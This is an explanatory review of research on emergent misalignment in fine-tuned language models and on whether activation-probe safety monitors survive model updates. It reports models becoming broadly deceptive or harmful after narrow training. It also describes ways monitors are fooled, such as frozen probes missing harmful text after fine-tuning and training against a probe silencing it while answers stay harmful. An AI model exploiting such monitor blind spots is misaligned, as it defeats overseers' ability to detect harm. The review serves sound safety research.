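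For the bad behaviour to stay narrow, a · x would have to be large for medical questions and close to zero for everything else. If it is 1 for medical questions and 0.9 for questions about holidays, the adapter moves the activations almost equally far in both cases. Training only on medical questions does nothing to lower the value for holiday questions.

### A shared direction in the activations

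In a follow-up, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) computed a "misalignment direction" by subtracting the model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. Removing this direction from the activations suppressed misaligned answers, even in models trained with larger adapters on other datasets.

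The rank-1 adapter's vector b was almost unrelated to the misalignment direction at the point where the adapter acts, but the two had similar effects on later layers. Their cosine similarity was only 0.04, and two random directions in a model of this width (5,120 dimensions) typically have a similarity of about 0.014.

An invented example shows how this is possible. Let the misalignment direction be (1, 0) and let b be (0.04, 0.999), so that their similarity is 0.04 and they are nearly at right angles. If a frozen later layer adds the two components of each vector, it gives 1 for the misalignment direction and about 1.04 for b, which is nearly the same output. A monitor that looked only for the misalignment direction at the adapter's own layer could therefore miss the change.

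Soligo's team also studied a version with nine rank-1 adapters. Six contributed to general misalignment, while two acted mainly on medical questions, the subject of the training data. So low rank alone doesn't make an adapter's effect broad.

### What the frozen layers already contain

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the relevant directions before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful, so the difference in activations reflected only the description. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four strongest directions of this difference. The sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with an expected 0.0008 for random sets.

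Adding these directions to the untouched model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Because no weights had changed, this is good evidence that the frozen layers can already produce the bad behaviour when steered towards it. Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. However, this also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so it may have blocked learning more generally.

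Different training data also seem to make use of the same parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three adapted versions of a small Qwen model and ranked its attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, by how far each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model:

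| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions. A head's output also depends on everything before it, so the result doesn't show that the adapters inside those heads caused the change.

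Studies disagree somewhat about how much the misalignment directions produced by different training data have in common. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared the directions of models trained on four kinds of data. The directions for financial and sports advice had a similarity of 0.57, but this fell to 0.04 after the activations were rescaled so that directions in which all activations vary a lot no longer dominated. The highest rescaled similarity was 0.27, between code and medicine. In a medical model, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the direction from code training did not help. Soligo's team had more success with directions taken from other models, so how well a direction transfers probably depends on the datasets.

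### Does low rank encourage broad change?

All the open models that Betley's team trained used low-rank adapters. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* (2025), the team's list of follow-up ideas, left open whether full fine-tuning would have the same effect. One reader predicted that the choice of method would matter a great deal, because a higher-rank adapter has more capacity to learn the specific task.

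Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, developed the same idea at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. On his account, a small adapter can't learn to write insecure code as a new skill, so training strengthens an existing character who would write such code. Misalignment should then peak at intermediate adapter ranks, because the smallest adapters learn too little and the largest can learn the skill itself.

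Cundy tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three training runs each, and on average misalignment peaked at about rank 50. But the overall rate was only about 2%, and most of it came from two questions. Some misalignment remained at the highest ranks, which shouldn't happen if the rank constraint were the only cause. Models that had learned the task better answered more often in code, which the judge tended to mark as incoherent, so part of the fall at high ranks could come from the scoring.

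Drake and Eberstadt ran a better test on a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. They included full fine-tuning and addressed the problem of code answers by counting coherent prose answers separately.

| What trains on insecure code | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapters | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Rank-8 adapters | 7.4% | 10.9% |
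| Rank-32 adapters | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Rank-64 adapters | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| All weights | 0.3% | at most 1.6% |

This supports the claim that low rank encourages broad change, though the highest misalignment rate was at rank 1, where Cundy's account predicts little effect. Misalignment stayed low at every learning rate Drake and Eberstadt tried for full fine-tuning, so a poor choice of learning rate probably doesn't explain the gap.

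The pattern does not extend far beyond this case. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the same model, misalignment was about 2% or less at every rank. In the 32-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning on other data produced misalignment rates of 21.7% for bad medical advice, 13.9% for risky financial advice and 6.4% for extreme sports. Developers therefore cannot avoid emergent misalignment just by training every weight.

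Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the result depends on the capacity of the trained part and the distance between the task and the existing bad character. Insecure code is distant, so only a constrained method falls back on that character, whereas bad medical advice is close enough for any method to reach it. This explanation fits their results. They also measured how much the misalignment direction mattered to the training loss in fully fine-tuned models, and this measure correctly ranked the four datasets by how much misalignment they caused. It could help a developer screen new data, though four datasets and one model family make a small test. Openly harmful content in the training data is a poor guide to how much misalignment the data will cause, since raters found the sports advice the most harmful of the four.

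### How broad is "broad"?

Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, argue that the usual scoring counts behaviour that isn't emergent. They distinguish between a model that has learned its task, one that carries the style of its training data into other subjects, and one whose character has changed, and argue that only the last should count. One of their models, trained on fiction, answered a serious question about scuba diving with a rambling story, and the usual judge marked it as misaligned. Another gave dangerous advice about an electrical outlet, apparently out of ignorance. When they gave the judge a description of the training data and instructions to count only changes of character, the measured rates of misalignment fell.

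In the discussion, Zephy Roe, who had replicated the models from Turner's team, raised the related concern that results based only on the eight selected questions are hard to interpret, because those questions can inflate the measured rate.

Jan Betley gave a reasonable defence of the original discovery, replying that whether a few selected questions are enough depends on the claim. He said a single question can show that the effect exists if it is far from the training data and the answers are clearly misaligned in ways unrelated to that data. He agreed that a few selected questions are a problem for claims about how much misalignment there is. He also thought that amount was hard even to define, since it isn't obvious whether a model that often gives stupid, barely coherent bad answers is more misaligned than one that occasionally gives clever, malicious ones.

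Roe agreed, but added that the paper reports only average rates, which make some of the models from Turner's team seem to misbehave more broadly than they do. A reader who sees "10% misaligned" may imagine a model that misbehaves occasionally on all kinds of prompts.

A newer benchmark takes up these complaints. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measure eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They drop test questions on the same subject as the training data, and they compare most models with a control trained on good answers to the same prompts. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the score is

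Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 60% to 80% thus scores 0.5, because it uses up half the remaining room.

The study trained eight open models on 13 datasets. The controls scored close to zero, so the bad answers in the training data caused the change. The older eight-question rate tracked the average score fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but it was a much weaker guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions on average, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18.

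### Which models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models it appeared consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and misbehaviour, and their most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, was one of the smaller ones. The two results are compatible because most of the datasets in their newer benchmark contain something other than insecure code. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on general ability tests, so some of its high score may reflect damage to the model.

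At the other extreme, Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, with an average score of 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the adapters had limited influence because they reached the attention matrices in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. But the adapters also covered the feedforward matrices in every layer, and Turner's team produced broad misbehaviour in a different model with only one rank-1 adapter, so limited coverage doesn't seem enough to explain the result.

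### Keeping the learned behaviour narrow

A narrow solution usually exists, but ordinary training tends not to produce it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Soligo's team, which found the general solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. Zhang and Weckauff's team also trained models on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, but none produced a clearly better-behaved model that had learned the training data equally well.

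Stopping fine-tuning early can help prevent broad misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs on insecure code, models had learned an average of 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before misalignment became statistically detectable, though a small increase could have gone unnoticed before then. With medical data, early stopping avoided misalignment in only 67% of cases, probably because bad medical advice is closer to general misbehaviour than insecure code is.

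Other methods restrict what training can change inside the model. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) adds a training penalty for strengthening a fixed set of internal features linked to misalignment. The penalty reduced misalignment by up to 95% without hurting task performance, but misalignment returned when training continued long enough, apparently through other features or layers. Freezing safety weights failed in a similar way when changes to other weights bypassed them.

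Suppressing the misalignment direction during training can backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted it from a 7-billion-parameter model's activations while fully fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. If the task requires 3 units along that direction and the researchers subtract 2 throughout training, the model learns to produce 5 to compensate, and it still produces 5 after they stop subtracting.

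Changing the training prompts worked better for insecure code. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour during training and removes it afterwards. The model can then produce insecure code by following the instruction, much as in Betley's security-course control, so training puts less pressure on it to change its general behaviour. In Drake and Eberstadt's test, this cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that prompts designed to elicit the suppressed behaviour can bring it back, so a developer would need to test for that too.

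If the adapted model misbehaves, the developer can detach an unmerged adapter and recover the original model. Further training is less certain to repair the adapter. Rao and colleagues at first found that 40 examples of good financial advice removed most of the misalignment, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

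## Safety monitors left unchanged while the model is fine-tuned

Some developers use small, pre-trained probes to check a language model's activations for signs of misuse while it runs. They often leave these probes unchanged when they update the model. In the main test of this practice, training a low-rank adapter (LoRA) made the fixed probes clearly worse in about half of all cases, while storing the model's weights at lower precision rarely did. The probes were fairly easy to repair because the activations still contained most of the information they relied on.

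### How a fixed probe goes wrong

A linear probe turns an activation vector h into a single number:

score = w · h + b

The developer fits the probe's weights w and constant b to labelled examples, then freezes them. The probe flags a request when its score is above zero.

Suppose w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and a harmful request produces h = (2, 1). Its score is w·h + b = 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the probe flags it. After fine-tuning, the same request produces h = (1, 2). The score is now 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the probe misses it, even though w and b are unchanged.

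The right repair depends on how fine-tuning affected harmless requests. Suppose a harmless request used to produce (0, 1), with a score of −2. If fine-tuning moved it in the same direction as the harmful request, to (−1, 2), it now scores −5. The harmful request still scores higher, at −1, so adding 3 to b fixes the probe. But if the harmless request moved to (1, 0), it now scores 1, which is higher than the harmful request. Changing b shifts both scores equally and can't correct that order, so the probe needs a new w.

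Researchers often evaluate probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would reveal the second failure but not the first.

### Adapters and lower precision

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on the chat models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Three were LoRA adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on refusals, and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last was QLoRA, here a refusal adapter on a quantised model.

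One monitor screened for harmful requests, one for personal information and one for high-stakes situations. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan fitted probes at six layers and trained five versions of each on different subsets of the data. That makes 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 combinations. Duan completed 2,520 of them because three of the quantised versions were not available for Gemma.

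A fall in AUC of at least 0.05 counted as a big drop, and a probe with an AUC below 0.70 counted as unusable. Every probe in the comparison had started with an AUC of 0.75 or higher.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
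| Activation-aware quantisation | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation is meant to preserve what the network computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it, so the direction of this result is unsurprising and the size of the gap is more useful to know. Merging the adapters made no real difference, as expected.

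The 2,520 tests are far from independent. The five versions of a probe share most of their training data, the merged adapters repeat the unmerged ones, and the main results depend on only eight trained adapters. The gap between quantisation and adapter training is large enough to hold despite this, but the exact percentages could easily differ for other adapters. Duan's conclusion that QLoRA is worse than LoRA is also uncertain, because the QLoRA figure covers only refusal training and the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of data.

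Duan worked alone, tested two fairly small models, and built the high-stakes monitor from synthetic templates. The contrast between LoRA and quantisation is no weaker when that monitor is excluded: 47.6% of the LoRA tests and 2.5% of the quantisation tests still show big drops.

### Which monitors failed most

The privacy monitor had big drops in 57.1% of its tests, compared with 35.9% for harmfulness, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. These rates include tests of quantisation, which caused only 16 of the study's 768 big drops. For adapter training alone, the rate must have been at least 81% for privacy and at most 12% for refusal-compliance.

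A small change in AUC can also hide a larger practical loss. The high-stakes monitor's median AUC fell by only 0.014, but when the threshold was set so that 1% of ordinary prompts caused a false alarm, the share of high-stakes prompts it caught fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points. The 11.7-point figure is imprecise because the test set had at most 150 ordinary prompts, so a 1% rate means only one or two false alarms.

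Duan suggests that the privacy monitor is fragile because it depends on fine details of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad concept like harmfulness. Another possible explanation is that some of the adapters were trained directly on personal information. This can't account for much, because in a later experiment the privacy monitor lost 0.13 to 0.15 after each of three updates, not just after privacy training.

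Duan's good result for refusal-compliance may not hold for other adapters. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained ordinary probes on the same set of prompts and then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals. The probes' AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.10 on average, compared with a median drop of 0.005 in Duan's experiment. After training on 256 examples, QLoRA reduced AUC slightly less than LoRA in the smaller model (0.093 against 0.097) and clearly less in the larger one (0.048 against 0.081). Duan's result is therefore not enough reason for a developer to skip retesting refusal monitors.

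### Why the information had moved

A fixed probe can fail because the model no longer represents the property, or because it represents the property in a different direction. To tell these apart, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases and calculated

recovery = (new probe's AUC − old probe's AUC after the update) / (AUC before the update − old probe's AUC after the update)

The median was 0.981, so the new probes regained almost everything. If fine-tuning had erased the distinction, harmful and harmless requests would produce the same mix of activations, and no choice of w could separate them. But a new probe might rely on a different clue from the original, so this test alone doesn't prove that the same information survived. Refusal signals can also survive inside a model that has stopped refusing.

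Duan's repair method gives stronger evidence because it keeps the old probe. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that turns the new activations h′ back into something close to the old ones. The repaired score is

w · (A h′) + b = (Aᵀw) · h′ + b

In the invented example, the second failure amounts to swapping the two coordinates, since (2, 1) became (1, 2) and (0, 1) became (1, 0). A swaps them back and restores the original scores of 2 and −2. This is the same as replacing w with (−1, 2), and the developer finds this correction without labelling any requests.

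Duan tested realignment in 216 cases. In 105 of them, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment fixed the other 111. The standard for success was lenient, requiring recovery of only half the lost AUC, but the measured recovery was much higher. The privacy monitor's AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random rotations and mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the improvement came from matching the two models.

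These results apply to properties of the prompt, whose correct labels stay the same when the model is updated. Deception is harder to monitor because the old model may have answered a prompt honestly while the new one lies. Fitting A on that prompt would map the new model's dishonest activations onto honest ones, which could hide the change the monitor is supposed to catch. In a small check of 12 cases, probes on the model's responses also deteriorated more than probes on prompts, by 0.082 compared with 0.030.

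### Probes based on distances

Bakker and Louizos tried to build probes that don't need repair. They choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new input by its angles to them:

r(x) = [θ(h(x), h(a₁)), …, θ(h(x), h(aₖ))]

Here θ is the angle between two activation vectors, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors. The probe takes only these k angles as input, not the raw activations. If an update rotated every activation in the same way, the angles would not change, as long as the anchors were also recomputed with the updated model.

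They tested one version that uses a single layer and another that joins the activations from six layers into one vector before measuring the angles. They also compared keeping the anchors' old activations with recomputing them after the update. The table shows the average change in AUC after refusal training with LoRA.

| Model and training examples | Ordinary probe | One layer, old anchors | One layer, recomputed anchors | Six layers, old anchors | Six layers, recomputed anchors |
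|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 256 | −0.097 | −0.068 | −0.040 | −0.033 | −0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 512 | −0.080 | −0.040 | −0.026 | −0.036 | −0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 | −0.081 | −0.130 | −0.067 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 512 | −0.051 | −0.065 | −0.033 | −0.004 | −0.009 |

The six-layer version held up much better than ordinary probes, especially on the larger model. But the single-layer version with old anchors did worse than ordinary probes on that model, and recomputing the anchors nearly doubled the six-layer version's loss in one row. The rotation argument therefore can't be the main explanation for the best results, as Bakker and Louizos acknowledge. Using several layers at once may matter more than using angles, because a shift in one layer then has less effect overall. Training an ordinary probe on all six layers together would show how much the anchors add.

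The number of angles depends only on the number of anchors, so the same probe can also run on a completely different model. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict whether a model's response was unsafe, then applied them to models the probes had not been trained on. On one dataset, these probes had an AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.949 for probes trained on the target model. On another, the AUCs were 0.836 and 0.875, respectively.

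Probes sometimes fail to transfer. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a maths solution will be correct scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.787, so the information was available in that model, but the old decision rule didn't fit it. Reusing a probe can save a developer a lot of labelling, but the developer would still need some labels from the new model to check whether the probe works.

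### Training the model to satisfy the probe

Ordinary fine-tuning shifts a probe's inputs as a side effect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies training a model directly to lower a probe's score. The researchers used LoRA to train two chat models that answered harmful requests, with a harmfulness probe as the training signal.

When the probe stayed frozen, the training loss fell to zero but the answers remained harmful, with ratings above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted in the same direction across the probe's boundary, much like the first failure in the invented example, so the probe stopped flagging harmful text even though the two groups were still separate. AUC alone might barely have shown the problem.

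The researchers then refitted the probe after every training step. Its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees over the run, and the answers became much less harmful. The same method with a dishonesty probe raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63, and to 0.75 with several probes at each layer. But the models trained against harmfulness rarely refused outright. They often reinterpreted the request as something innocent or produced broken text.

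Probes fitted from scratch after this training still distinguished harmful from harmless text, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before the training. The researchers conclude that training against a probe doesn't have to make a model harder to monitor. But the main test used existing answers from a dataset, so it shows that the trained models still represent harm in text they read and is weaker evidence about text they write. In one case, a model turned a request about a bomb into a harmless dessert recipe, and the new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so it may partly be tracking the topic.

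### Do interpretability tools carry over?

Some researchers monitor models with sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into a small number of features from a long list and rebuild the activation from them. People can interpret many of these features. Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so it would help if an autoencoder trained on a base model also worked on the chat model made from it.

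In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model still works on the chat version. They replaced the chat model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. In Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, the base model's autoencoder did almost as well as one trained on the chat model. It failed in the first version of Gemma 2B, whose chat training had changed the weights unusually far. It also failed on under 1% of tokens, mostly ones at the start of a text, whose activations are exceptionally large. Further training on 5 million tokens repaired the Mistral autoencoder, while training one from scratch took 800 million.

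Tests on the next Gemma generation were more favourable. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that using the base model's autoencoder raised prediction loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. *Gemma Scope* (2024) also reports good transfer. Its explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds a few new ones that matter little for predicting the next word.

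But a safety monitor may need just those few. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base autoencoders with versions further trained on chat data. Both preserved text prediction about equally well in a Gemma chat model, but the refusal direction rebuilt by the base version had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the real one, compared with 0.98 for the chat version. Squaring these shows that about 26% of the first rebuilt direction's squared length is perpendicular to the real direction, compared with 4% for the second.

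Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a sharper contrast between changes in activations and changes in the features extracted from them, using a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters. After full fine-tuning on a reasoning task, the activations at layer 22 had a similarity of 0.960 with the original ones, but the features that a frozen autoencoder extracted from them had a similarity of only 0.557. After safety training, the figures were 0.980 and 0.707.

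Chopra interprets the drop in feature similarity as real change inside the model. Some of the drop may come from the autoencoder's thresholds, which keep a feature at zero until its signal is strong enough. With a threshold of 1, a feature drops to zero when its signal falls from 1.05 to 0.95. Either way, high similarity between raw activations is a poor reason to trust a tool built before fine-tuning. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.96, the new activation can have a component perpendicular to the old one that is 28% of the new activation's length.

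Low reconstruction error isn't enough to show that a transferred autoencoder is useful. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders for fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error than those for base models but were far worse at detecting machine-written text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with some parts frozen scored 0.88 for interpretability, almost as high as the 0.90 for fully trained ones. A developer who reuses an autoencoder for monitoring therefore needs to test it on the monitoring task.

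### Retesting after an update

Duan recommends retesting monitors after any training of the weights and doing quick spot checks after quantisation. The retest should run labelled prompts through the updated model and apply the old probe with its old threshold. The developer can then compare missed cases and false alarms with the earlier figures. AUC is also useful, but it can't show whether the threshold still works.

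Rechecking a monitor after fine-tuning may take more data than researchers typically use. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, measuring it on 150 harmless prompts gives a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 for 10,000 prompts. For a monitor of the model's own behaviour, such as lying, someone also has to label new responses, because the old labels describe the model's responses before fine-tuning.

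If the old probe fails, the developer can compare its AUC with that of a newly trained probe to help choose a repair. When the old probe still ranks examples well, moving the threshold may be enough. When only the new probe works, the developer can realign the old one or replace it. If neither works, the property may be easier to detect at another layer, or the monitor may have to use the model's outputs. Realignment requires activations from the old model, so the developer has to keep either the old weights or a stored set of activations. After any repair, the developer needs to test the probe on prompts that were not used in the repair.

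A developer with many monitors can start by checking those most likely to fail. Duan trained a predictor of these failures on facts available before the update, such as the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. When there was only time to recheck 30% of the monitors, using the predictor to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in accuracy than simpler methods did. On a model it had not been trained on, the predictor ranked monitors barely better than a lookup table did, so developers who use it to order their checks still need to run them.

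The developer can also avoid some of the problem by placing adapters only in layers after the one the probe reads, so that the old test results for prompts still apply. But the probe then can't detect changes in what the later layers do until the model's output is fed back to the model as input.
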